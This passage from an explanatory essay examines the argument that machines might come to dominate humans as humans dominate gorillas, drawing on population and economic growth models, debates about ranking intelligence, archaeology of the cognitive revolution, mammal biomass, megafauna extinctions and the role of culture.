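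The curve fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7 per cent. The group calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But if extended far enough back, the curve absurdly puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

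In the middle of 1960, 66.37 years were left (2026.87 minus 1960.5). Raised to the power 0.99, this is 63.6, and 179 billion divided by 63.6 is 2.81 billion people. The real population was 3.04 billion, according to Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*. In the middle of 2020, 6.37 years were left, and the same calculation gives 28.6 billion people, but the real population was 7.79 billion.

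| Middle of | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.71 |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.28 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.08 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 6.96 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.79 |

For thirty years there were more people than the formula predicted. Brad Willms calculates in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. After that, the formula's predictions quickly overtook the actual population. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected 8.2 billion people for July 2026, whereas the formula predicted an infinite population four months later.

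The trend had broken much earlier. The formula gives a yearly growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is about 1.6 per cent in 1963 and 29 per cent in 2023. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* reports that the real rate peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9 per cent by 2023. (Older estimates put the peak in the late 1960s, at 2.1 per cent.) Because population grew faster than the formula required in the 1960s, the totals alone still seemed to fit the formula well in 1990, decades after growth had begun to slow.

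The growth could not have continued for long in any case. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that under the formula the population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. The growth stopped because people had fewer children, a choice that Cohen says von Foerster did not allow for. His criticism is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which proposed a "peoplo-stat" to control the population and said that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. According to Shendruk, the birth rate has since fallen by roughly that much.

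In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. When p is 1, the inverse of the population, 1/N, falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the critical date. Yakovenko found such a line for the years from about 1700 to 2000, and it reaches zero, implying an infinite population, in 2030. The line does not fit the rest of history, though von Foerster had assumed it did. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE growth was roughly exponential, and the population took about three thousand years to triple. Growth then accelerated slowly until about 1700, when it switched to the faster course. Yakovenko attributes this change to industry and fossil fuels.

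Since 2000 the data have departed from the line. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a drop to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast deserves less trust than his account of the past. He took the shape of the peak from a quantum physics formula for lines that approach each other without crossing, and that formula makes the decline a mirror image of the rise, regardless of births and deaths. The Census Bureau projects 9 billion people by 2039 and a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. At the current growth of about 70 million people a year, the population will probably pass Yakovenko's maximum within a year or two.

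### The same equation for the economy

Growth in world output, the value of everything people produce in a year, slowed less than population growth, because people who had fewer children often became richer. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, therefore fitted the growth equation to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are rough. The first, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

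Roodman added random shocks to the equation to represent events like the Black Death, and ran it thousands of times to produce alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. His estimate of p was 0.55, well above zero. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way, and the chance that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69.

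Roodman explains the feedback in a plainer account for his employer, the funder Open Philanthropy. A thousand farmers can all use the same idea about ploughing at once, though not the same plough. An imaginary economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy then adds four units to each input, raising it from two to six. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36, compared with the fourfold rise in the previous generation.

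Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Robert Solow, the economist who developed the best-known one, joked about the difference between a quantity that eventually exceeds any bound and one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Roodman replies that the fixed rate is an odd assumption, because richer societies spend more on research.

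The odds of 10^69 to 1 hold only if the model is right, and Roodman's own tests give reasons to doubt it. He fitted the model to the data up to a given year and checked whether the next figure fell in the range the model predicted. Output was near or above the top of the range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been low relative to the predictions since 1990. A smooth curve with his value of p that reaches infinity in 2047 would have grown by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but actual growth since 2000 averaged about 3.7 per cent.

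Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the time new ideas take to spread is enough to prevent it. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could shoot up or crash, and he names AI as the most likely cause of another great acceleration. Other models of the same history do not produce infinite output. In the demographer Ronald Lee's model, growth stays faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. The economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of exponential periods, each faster than the last, and suggests that in the next one output might double within days.

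None of these models includes intelligence as a variable. Output could follow Roodman's curve for decades while people remained the most intelligent agents on the planet, and machines could become more intelligent than people while output grew by 3 per cent a year. The failure of von Foerster's prediction is therefore a good reason to distrust dates extrapolated from a growth curve, but it is not evidence against the argument about gorillas.

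### Can minds be ranked?

Humans can lose first place in intelligence only if intelligence can be ranked. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), published on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly denies that it can. He writes that intelligence "is not a single dimension", so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a horse. Nobody has a scientific way to do it. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways.

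Kelly is right that nature does not supply weights for the different dimensions, but "meaningless" goes too far, because some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. Suppose Anna gets 90 in maths and 60 in French, and Ben gets 70 and 75. Anna is ahead on a plain average, by 75 to 72.5, but if French counts double, Ben is ahead by 73 to 70. Which of them is the better pupil depends on the weights. A third pupil, Carl, who gets 30 and 20, comes last under any weights.

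Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), first replies to Kelly that a machine could exceed humans in every dimension that matters, as Anna and Ben both exceed Carl. He then argues that a machine would not need to exceed humans in every dimension. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it.

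Russell agrees with Kelly that there is no single scale of intelligence, but they disagree about whether this makes people safer. Russell's argument is stronger, since the chimpanzees' memory did not protect them. His example leaves open which abilities did matter. The answer cannot be "whichever ones lead to dominance", or premise 3 would be trivially true.

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, agents can be ranked by intelligence without mentioning dominance. An ability counts for more if it helps in more situations. Planning counts for more than remembering where acorns are, for example, because it helps at sea and in court as well as in the woods. People can still disagree about which situations to include, so two agents of similar ability may have no definite order, and the singularity may have no exact date. But when one agent is far more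 able than another, nearly every reasonable choice of situations ranks them the same way.

Kelly also predicts, without relying on the word "smarter", that a general-purpose mind will never do everything as well as specialised ones, because engineers always face trade-offs. He notes that machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut people, but two centuries after the industrial revolution no single machine beats an average human at every physical task. His prediction may be true without protecting people much. No single machine does everything a horse can do either, yet machines replaced most working horses. A machine that could call on thousands of specialised programs would not need to have all their skills itself.

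### Which humans?

Writers on the singularity also differ in which humans they compare machines with. In *Summary*, an account of Thorstad's paper, Riley Harris describes machines "much smarter than the average human". Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass every human, however clever, and Kurzweil places the singularity at the point when machines far exceed all human brainpower combined. These standards can be met at different times. In chess, computers were beating ordinary players long before they beat Kasparov. Two people who disagree about whether the singularity has happened may only be comparing machines with different humans.

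The argument from human dominance should compare machines with humanity working together, including its companies, governments and libraries. Humans control what happens to gorillas because many people cooperate and use what earlier people learned. Individuals do not dominate gorillas on their own, and even a hunter with a rifle depends on a weapon that no single person could make from raw ore. Comparing a machine with the average person is too weak a test, because a machine slightly cleverer than average would add about as much to the world's intelligence as one more bright graduate, which would not be enough for it to take over. Comparing it with the best expert in each field is a harder test, but still a comparison with individuals.

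Comparing machines with humans and their organisations, rather than with individuals, also avoids an odd result. Companies and governments are agents, and many can achieve things that no individual could. If machines only had to outdo individuals, we would have to say that organisations surpassed individual humans thousands of years ago. Organisations consist of people, so it makes more sense to count them on the human side.

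Combining people does not always make them better at a task. In 1999 Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a chess game over the Internet, in which they chose their moves by vote. A large group can do better than any individual at building an airliner, because the work divides into parts and people can check one another's results. Humanity's best performance may therefore come from a single expert or a large organisation, depending on the task.

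A fair comparison is between what all people could do together and what all machines could do together. A computer program can run in many copies, so a million machines, each about as good as a competent engineer, might achieve more than humanity could, even if none of them was better than the best human engineer. They might also interfere with one another's work, like voters choosing a chess move.

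A comparison of human and machine ability must also specify whether the humans may use the machines. If humanity gets credit for everything its machines can do, machines could become better than people at every mental task and humanity would still rank first, as long as people controlled the machines. Premise 4, which is about ability, would then depend on who controls the machines, which is the subject of premise 5. The comparison is clearer if the humans may use their books, laws and ordinary tools, but not machines that do their thinking for them. People judged chess this way in 1997, when nobody claimed that a human was still the world's best player because a human could switch on Deep Blue.

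## What was the cognitive revolution, and how far does human dominance reach?

The cognitive revolution is a supposed leap in human thought and language that turned a fairly rare African ape into the dominant animal on Earth. (Psychologists use the same name for an unrelated movement of the 1950s.) Popular histories date the leap to about 70,000 years ago, but many archaeologists now doubt that it happened. Human dominance over other large animals is much less controversial. People and their livestock now make up about 95 per cent of the weight of all mammals. Human control over insects and microbes is far weaker.

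### The case for a revolution

The historian Yuval Noah Harari popularised the phrase "cognitive revolution" in *Sapiens*, his history of humankind. In his account, *Homo sapiens* was for a long time one clever social ape among several human species. Then, according to the blog Farnam Street's summary of his account, a mutation about 70,000 years ago gave people a uniquely complex language, and they began to cooperate flexibly in large groups.

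In *Why humans run the world* (2015), Harari argues that other animals can cooperate in large numbers or flexibly, but not both. Bees work together in their thousands, but a hive under threat cannot "execute the queen and establish a republic". Wolves and chimpanzees are more flexible, but only in small groups whose members know one another. Humans can do both because they share beliefs about things that exist only in their stories, such as nations and money. Two soldiers who have never met will fight on the same side if they believe in the same king. A new story can also change how millions of people behave without any change in their genes. Harari's example is France in 1789, where people switched almost overnight from believing in the divine right of kings to the sovereignty of the people.

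The example supports his mechanism much better than his date. It shows what strangers can do once they share a story, but not when people first told such stories, and no excavation can recover what hunters believed 70,000 years ago.

The Stanford archaeologist Richard Klein proposed an earlier version of the leap that relies more on objects. Klein (1995), in *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*, lists ten novelties that he first finds between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, including indisputable art, bone needles, fishing, elaborate graves, and good stone carried for scores or even hundreds of kilometres. He infers that the brain had changed, because some earlier advances in behaviour had roughly coincided with brain growth. The brain had already been about its present size for 100,000 years, so on his account the change must have been in its internal organisation, which skulls barely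 record. Klein acknowledges this difficulty, and says in Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002) that his idea "isn't testable" at present.

He compares people who lived in the same South African caves at different times. From about 120,000 to 60,000 years ago, the inhabitants made good stone knives, buried their dead and hunted eland, a large and docile antelope. They almost never hunted buffalo, which are more dangerous, and they did not fish or leave clear signs of art. People who moved in about 20,000 years ago did all three. Drought had kept people away for the 40,000 years in between, so we cannot tell from the caves whether the change took 100 years or 40,000.

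Klein also has to explain how one mutation could do so much. He points to a gene that geneticists at Oxford had recently linked to language. People with a damaged version struggle to understand speech and writing, though they usually score normally on nonverbal tests. This shows that damage to one gene can impair language, which is much easier than creating it. Geneticists later found the modern human variant in Neanderthals too, as American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* notes, so it cannot be what set *Homo sapiens* apart.

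### The archaeologists who find no revolution

McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, reviewed the African evidence and found many of the supposed novelties tens of thousands of years before the proposed revolution. Blades, bone tools, specialised hunting, long-distance trade and pigments appear in Africa's Middle Stone Age, which began 250,000 to 300,000 years ago. They appear at sites far apart in space and time, which suggests that people developed modern behaviour piece by piece. McBrearty and Brooks blame the idea of a sudden revolution on a "profound Eurocentric bias". This charge is unfair to Klein, who also thought the change began in Africa.

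Of the well-known African finds below, the first three are older than both Harari's date for the revolution and Klein's, and the fourth is older than Klein's:

| Place | What people left there | Age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Africa | shell beads | more than 130,000 |
| Blombos Cave, South Africa | engraved pieces of ochre, a red pigment | 75,000 to 100,000 |
| Katanda, Democratic Republic of the Congo | barbed bone harpoons | about 90,000 |
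| Panga ya Saidi, Kenya | the first tools of the Later Stone Age | about 67,000 |
| Enkapune Ya Muto, Kenya | ostrich eggshell beads | about 40,000 |

Klein had answers to the early finds known in 2002. The Katanda harpoons show less wear than the animal bones around them, so they may have come from a younger layer above. He also asked why people left so few carvings if they could carve bone 90,000 years ago. He suggested that the exceptions might be the work of "an occasional premodern Leonardo". He said that numerous modern artefacts from Africa that were indisputably much older than 45,000 years would prove him wrong.

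The evidence has since moved far in that direction. In 2002 the beads from Enkapune Ya Muto appeared to be the oldest jewellery in the world. According to *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, people in northern Africa were using shell beads more than three times as long ago. The ochre from Blombos is less decisive. *Palaeoproteomic investigation of archaeological sediments associated with ochre use* says only that people "arguably" engraved it with symbolic intent, since a crosshatched pattern might be a message or a doodle. Beads are stronger evidence of symbolic intent because they have no obvious practical use.

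Genetic evidence also counts against such a late mutation. The ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa separated from everyone else's about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The Khoisan have language like everyone else, so *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* infers that the capacity for language is at least as old as the split. A mutation that arose in eastern Africa 50,000 years ago could have reached the Khoisan only through later interbreeding. That is possible, but it complicates an explanation that Klein had recommended as the simplest. The paper still treats language as a trigger for the engravings that people made tens of thousands of years later, so it keeps something like Klein's cause but rejects his date.

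Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reject both the sudden leap and its apparent alternative, a steady build-up across Africa. They find that innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of little change. They conclude that people had similar mental abilities throughout, and that behaviour varied for several reasons, above all population size and how well groups were connected.

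Connections between groups matter because a small group can lose a skill. Suppose a band of hunters has a one in ten chance in each generation of forgetting how to make harpoons, perhaps because the two people who know how drown. On its own, the band will keep the skill for about ten generations on average. If five such bands meet regularly and can relearn from one another, the skill disappears only if all five lose it in the same generation, which has a one in 100,000 chance of happening.

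The *Pan-African model* offers some support for this. In its simulations, the population of southern Africa starts to grow about 95,000 years ago and peaks around 80,000 years ago, a period when people were engraving ochre at Blombos and ostrich eggshells at Diepkloof. But better tools also help feed more people, so the inventions might have caused the growth. Klein objected to explanations of this kind for another reason. Most of Africa's population seems to have shrunk in the drought between 60,000 and 30,000 years ago, so a population boom is unlikely to have started a revolution then.

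Expert opinion has changed since 2002, when Stanford Magazine reported that most anthropologists accepted a sudden flowering of culture, though few accepted Klein's proposed mutation. A recent study of a site in Lesotho, *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage*, mentions in passing that the standard list of modern behaviours is "now largely discredited". The idea of a single birthplace has also lost support. *Regional variability in the Acheulian to Middle Stone Age transition* dates the earliest fossils of the *Homo sapiens* lineage to about 286,000 years ago in northern Africa, 259,000 in southern Africa and possibly 233,000 in eastern Africa, and describes human evolution as involving the whole continent.

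Both sides have also inferred what early minds were like from the objects people left behind. Stibbard-Hawkes (2025), in *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*, questions this by looking at what present-day hunter-gatherers use. Songs and stories leave nothing to dig up, and carved wood usually rots, so people who left no art may still have had plenty of it. This is a bigger problem for Klein, whose argument depends on the absence of early art meaning that people could not make it.

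But one of Klein's facts still needs explaining. Modern humans moved into the Middle East about 100,000 years ago but withdrew when the climate cooled. People who left Africa around 50,000 years ago fared much better, and most of the ancestry of people outside Africa today comes from them. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* traces some of their stone-working methods back to Panga ya Saidi, and says that their advantage over earlier *Homo sapiens* still requires "a compelling explanation". They may have had better minds, or only better equipment and a larger population.

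### What the dispute changes

If Harari or Klein is right, a small change in the brain gave a minor species power over the planet. That would support the inference Bostrom draws from comparing Kanzi the bonobo with Edward Witten, that slight differences between minds can lead to enormous differences in what they achieve. If Scerri and Will are right, people had minds much like ours for 200,000 years or more without dominating much of the world. On their account, intelligence may have been necessary, but people also needed larger populations, contact between groups and a large stock of knowledge passed down from earlier generations.

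A slow start is compatible with a sudden rise later. Scerri and Will think humans took many millennia to reach the "critical mass" at which each generation could reliably add to what it had learned from the last. After that, human power could have grown quickly without any change in the brain. Practical Ethics' *A Second Human Singularity?* compares a similar process to the technological singularity. It describes researchers who think the biology of the brain stopped changing 60,000 to 70,000 years ago, and that people then became cleverer by teaching one another, with each advance making the next easier.

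The dispute covers only about the last 300,000 years. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor five or six million years ago by Klein's estimate, and the human brain began to expand greatly about 2.5 million years ago. A supporter of premise 2 can therefore give up the claim of a cognitive revolution and still hold that humans dominate because of how their minds differ from those of apes. Bostrom's version begins millions of years ago and does not need a leap at any particular date. Premise 1 is safer still, because it concerns what humans can do now.

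### What the mammals weigh

Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the combined weight of all their members. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the biomass of every major group of living things, and their figures imply that wild animals make up only about 4 per cent of mammals by weight. Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, made a more detailed estimate for mammals and got a similar result:

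| Mammals | Weight (million tonnes) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock and pets | 630 | 58% |
| Humans | 390 | 36% |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 | 4% |
| Wild land mammals | 20 | 2% |

There are about three kilograms of wild land mammal for each person alive. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), the world's dogs weigh as much as all wild land mammals.

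The figures for wild mammals are the least certain, because researchers have worldwide counts for only about 6 per cent of land species and must estimate the rest. Critics using a different method estimated 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answer that ten species account for about 85 per cent of that weight, and that the method gives unreasonably large populations. The disagreement matters little for human dominance, because even if wild land mammals weighed 60 million tonnes instead of 20, all wild mammals together would make up only 9 per cent of the total weight of mammals, including humans and livestock.

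Most of the imbalance is recent. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) puts the human population 70,000 years ago at perhaps a few hundred thousand. At an average of 50 kilograms each, 300,000 people would have weighed 15,000 tonnes. That is roughly 0.01 per cent of the total weight of land mammals 100,000 years ago, which was about 120 million tonnes.

As late as 1850, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, as much as humans and their domestic mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Since then, the combined weight of humans and domestic mammals has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes, while that of wild mammals has fallen by more than half. Fossil fuels, fertiliser, better crops and cleared land made most of the human growth possible. Whether or not the brain changed in the Stone Age, it did not suddenly improve in 1850, so much of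 the present imbalance comes from what people have learned and built.

Human dominance also shows in movement. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) describes a measure that multiplies the weight of a species by the distance it travels in a year. On this measure, human walking alone is six times the movement of all wild land mammals, birds, insects and other arthropods combined.

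Total weight is only a rough guide to dominance. All cattle together weigh slightly more than all people, and plants weigh thousands of times more than either, but neither cattle nor plants decide what happens to humans. The figures are evidence of human dominance because they depend so much on human decisions. There are hundreds of millions of pigs because people want pork, and a farmer decides what each pig eats, whether it breeds and when it dies.

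### The extinction of the large mammals

Humans had power over some very large animals long before they had farms. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more. Only 11 survived the extinctions, including the elephants, most of the rhinoceroses and the hippopotamus. The rest, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, mostly died out between about 50,000 and 4,000 years ago.

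Researchers have argued for more than two centuries about whether people or the climate caused these extinctions. Svenning and colleagues blame people, largely because of which animals died and where. The losses were much more concentrated among large species than in any other extinction of the past 66 million years, and hunters would be expected to prefer large animals. Losses were moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived beside humans for longest. Europe and northern Asia lost more, the Americas lost still more, and Australia lost almost all of its large animals. Climate change on its own does not explain this pattern well, since many of the same kinds of animals had survived earlier ice ages.

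The dates of the extinctions in the Americas also suggest that people caused them. Research described in University of Alaska Fairbanks' *First Americans hunted largest game through Western Hemisphere* finds that the extinctions moved south as people did. Mammoths and horses were gone from Alaska by about 13,300 years ago, and the large animals that the Clovis people hunted further south were gone by 12,800. Giant ground sloths in South America lasted until about 11,600. Prates, Medina and Perez (2025), in *Extinct megafauna dominated human subsistence in southern South America*, found that such large animals were the main prey there until they disappeared, contrary to some archaeologists' earlier objection that South Americans rarely ate them.

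The evidence for climate as a cause comes mostly from North America, where researchers use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to estimate human and animal populations. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, linked three extinctions to hunting and found five others more consistent with climate change. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, analysed the same data with another statistical method and found that the declines correlated with climate but not with human numbers.

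Two teams thus drew different conclusions from the same dates, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either. Other archaeologists objected that no accurate measure of population exists for North America in this period, but Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) stood by their result in a reply. Overhunting also would not require many hunters. For example, if a herd of 10,000 mammoths would grow by 2 per cent a year without hunting, and hunters kill 3 per cent a year, the herd shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. Nobody would notice so slow a decline, but fewer than 100 mammoths would be left after 460 years.

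The evidence from the rest of the world also favours a human cause. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used the genes of large animal species that survive today to reconstruct their past numbers. They linked the declines to the spread of *Homo sapiens* and not to climate. People were probably the main cause overall, with climate making some species easier to wipe out. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions* similarly describes the environment as influencing how vulnerable species were.

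The extinctions are evidence of power without much foresight. The hunters of South America presumably wanted their main source of meat to last, but they drove the giant sloths to extinction, probably without knowing it. Svenning and colleagues also mention emerging evidence that earlier human species had begun to reduce large animal numbers before *Homo sapiens* spread around the world. If that is right, some human power over other animals is much older than the supposed cognitive revolution.

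### The position of the great apes

Chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans are all endangered or critically endangered, mainly because people clear their forests and hunt them. According to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*, people in the region ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, more than half of an earlier estimate of 2 million tonnes for the mammals of the region's forests. Villagers mainly hunt animals on the ground, but the spread of guns increasingly threatens primates in the trees as well.

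When apes recover, it is also because of people. Mountain gorillas were down to a few hundred in the 1980s, and there are now more than a thousand. Governments protected their forests, rangers removed snares, vets treated the sick, and tourists paid to see them. Greater human tolerance has helped other animals too. Svenning and colleagues report that the number of grey wolves in Europe has risen by more than 1,800 per cent since the 1960s.

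A gorilla can kill a tourist who comes too close, but people would then decide whether to shoot it, move it or leave it alone. The fate of gorillas as a species depends largely on conflicts among humans, such as those between poachers and rangers or between loggers and conservationists, and gorillas have no say in how these are resolved.

### Where humans do not dominate

Human control over insects and microbes is much weaker. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the soil contains about 10 million trillion arthropods, mostly mites and springtails, which is more than a billion for each person. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that bacteria weigh over a thousand times as much as humanity. Most bacteria live deep underground, where people have almost no effect on them.

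As the cattle show, a species can be numerous without getting its way, but humans also often lose direct conflicts with small organisms. People have fought mosquitoes for more than a century, and malaria still kills over half a million people a year. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and the virus that causes Covid-19 had reached every continent within about a year of its discovery. Humans have won some of these conflicts, such as by eradicating smallpox in the 1970s. But nobody could eradicate all bacteria, and nobody would want to, because people need them to digest food and keep soil fertile.

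Klotz gives a different reason not to call humans successful: people choose measures on which they do well. Cyanobacteria have existed for billions of years, so they are far ahead of humans if success means lasting a long time. This is a fair warning about the word "success", but lasting a long time is not the same as getting one's way when interests conflict.

Premise 1 is therefore true of humans' dominance over the other large animals, but not over all life. The narrower claim is enough for the comparison with gorillas. Microbes and insects are hard to dominate because they are tiny, numerous and quick to breed. A bacterium that divides every twenty minutes can have a billion descendants in ten hours, while a human generation takes more than twenty years. Humans far outnumber gorillas, but in size and speed of breeding, people are much more like gorillas than like bacteria, so these exceptions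 are less reassuring than they might seem.

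## Did individual intelligence or shared culture make humans dominant?

Humans dominate other large animals mainly through knowledge and technology that many people built up over generations. Individual intelligence also contributed, because no other animal could learn and improve so much knowledge. Some researchers give most of the credit to the individual brain, which plans and invents better than any other animal's, while others give it to culture, meaning whatever people learn from one another.

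Premise 2 attributes human dominance to cognitive abilities, which looks doubtful if humans became dominant through shared culture rather than individual intelligence. If human power came from millions of people sharing what they knew, it is also possible that a single brilliant computer would be no more powerful than a brilliant person living in isolation.

### The case for the individual brain

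In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how the animals of five million years ago would have looked to an observer. Predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had horns, shells and poisons. The ancestors of humans, whom he calls "the Squishy Things", had soft fingers and no weapons. The observer would not have expected them to make steel, which their bodies could not produce, or to alter DNA, which is too small for fingers to handle. Yudkowsky mocks people who say that intelligence is no match for a gun, since intelligence is what produced guns.

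This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence is a talent for passing exams, but it is weaker as evidence about individual brains, because Yudkowsky treats the whole species as one inventor. He writes that a single trick tamed fire, cultivated wheat and cured smallpox, but the people who tamed fire died long before anyone planted wheat.

Pinker (2010), in *The cognitive niche*, explains how reasoning could give one species power over others. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would be better off keeping it. Over many generations, prey therefore evolve defences and predators evolve ways round them. Humans can devise a trap, or a way to remove a plant's poison, within a lifetime, but their prey can respond only by evolving, which is too slow. Vinge had also said that humans solve problems faster than natural selection does, and Pinker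 adds a reason why this leads to dominance.

Pinker's example comes from the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, who described how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They smoke the animal out with a slow-burning crust from old termite nests, block the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. Once, after they had dug several holes and missed, one man tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knocking. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt.

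The knotted vine may have been one man's idea, but the hunters presumably learned about the insects and the termite nests from their elders. Pinker accepts this, and argues that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. For example, a hunter who discovers a better trap gains more from it if he can explain it to a neighbour and get a favour in return. Pinker's account is less individualistic than Yudkowsky's, though it still relies on people understanding why their methods work.

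### Why clever explorers starved

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain human success. They ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25 and −35 °C.

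To keep warm, you need a parka made from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. You have to scrape and stretch the skins, then sew them with sinew thread. There are no trees to burn, so you have to carve a lamp from soapstone and fuel it with seal fat. To get the fat, you find a seal's breathing hole under the snow and stand over it in the dark with a harpoon, perhaps for hours. Boyd and his co-authors do not think you would work all this out in time to survive.

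The British explorer Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and three years' food, and the ice trapped him at King William Island the following year. When food ran short, his men abandoned the ships and walked. All of them died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. Boyd, in *Culture*, puts the number of deaths at 129 and says that Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years. The island's main harbour has an Inuit name meaning "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there from 1903. He asked the local Netsilik Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

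The comparison is somewhat unfair to Franklin. Amundsen had only six companions, whereas Franklin's men outnumbered the small groups the Inuit lived in, and even good hunters might have struggled to feed so many. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened them. But other European explorers starved where local people lived well, and those who survived often did so because local people helped them.

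A case from Greenland avoids some of these problems. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the small, isolated Polar Inuit group, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. When explorers visited decades later, the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. People remembered these things but could not make them until about 1862, when Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought the skills back. The population had been shrinking, and it then began to grow. Disease may explain some of the decline, but if people had no kayaks in 1850, it was probably not because they needed them less than in 1820.

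Both cases show that people with normal human brains can be helpless without the right knowledge. They cannot show that brains were unimportant, because the British sailors and the Inuit had equally good ones. Amundsen learned to live on the island in two winters, but a chimpanzee would not have learned to sew a parka from the Netsilik even in ten.

### How culture outdoes its members

Boyd and colleagues show that copying does not make a group more successful just by sparing most people the work of learning for themselves. Suppose that knowing how to hunt well this year brings in 10 units of food, and that working it out for yourself uses up 3, leaving 7. While copiers are rare, they copy people whose methods are up to date and get nearly 10, so copying spreads. But the herds move, and as copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, whose methods may be out of date.

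If a bad method brings in nothing, copying spreads until only 70 per cent of copiers have a good one. Copiers then average 7, the same as people who work things out for themselves. The whole group is no better off than if nobody had ever copied, and copying has only allowed some people to avoid effort.

Culture raises the average only if it helps the group produce better knowledge. One way is for people to work things out when the evidence is clear and copy others when it is not. Another is to start from what earlier people achieved. It is hard to design a good bow from nothing but fairly easy to improve one, and a son who starts with his father's improved bow can improve it again. People can also copy whoever is most successful, even without knowing which of that person's habits matter.

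The Inuit kayak keel developed this way. In 1824 a Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to shoot from his kayak without drifting off course, so he fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European rudder. The plate was noisy and often came loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates turned out to work, and over the next fifty years other hunters improved them.

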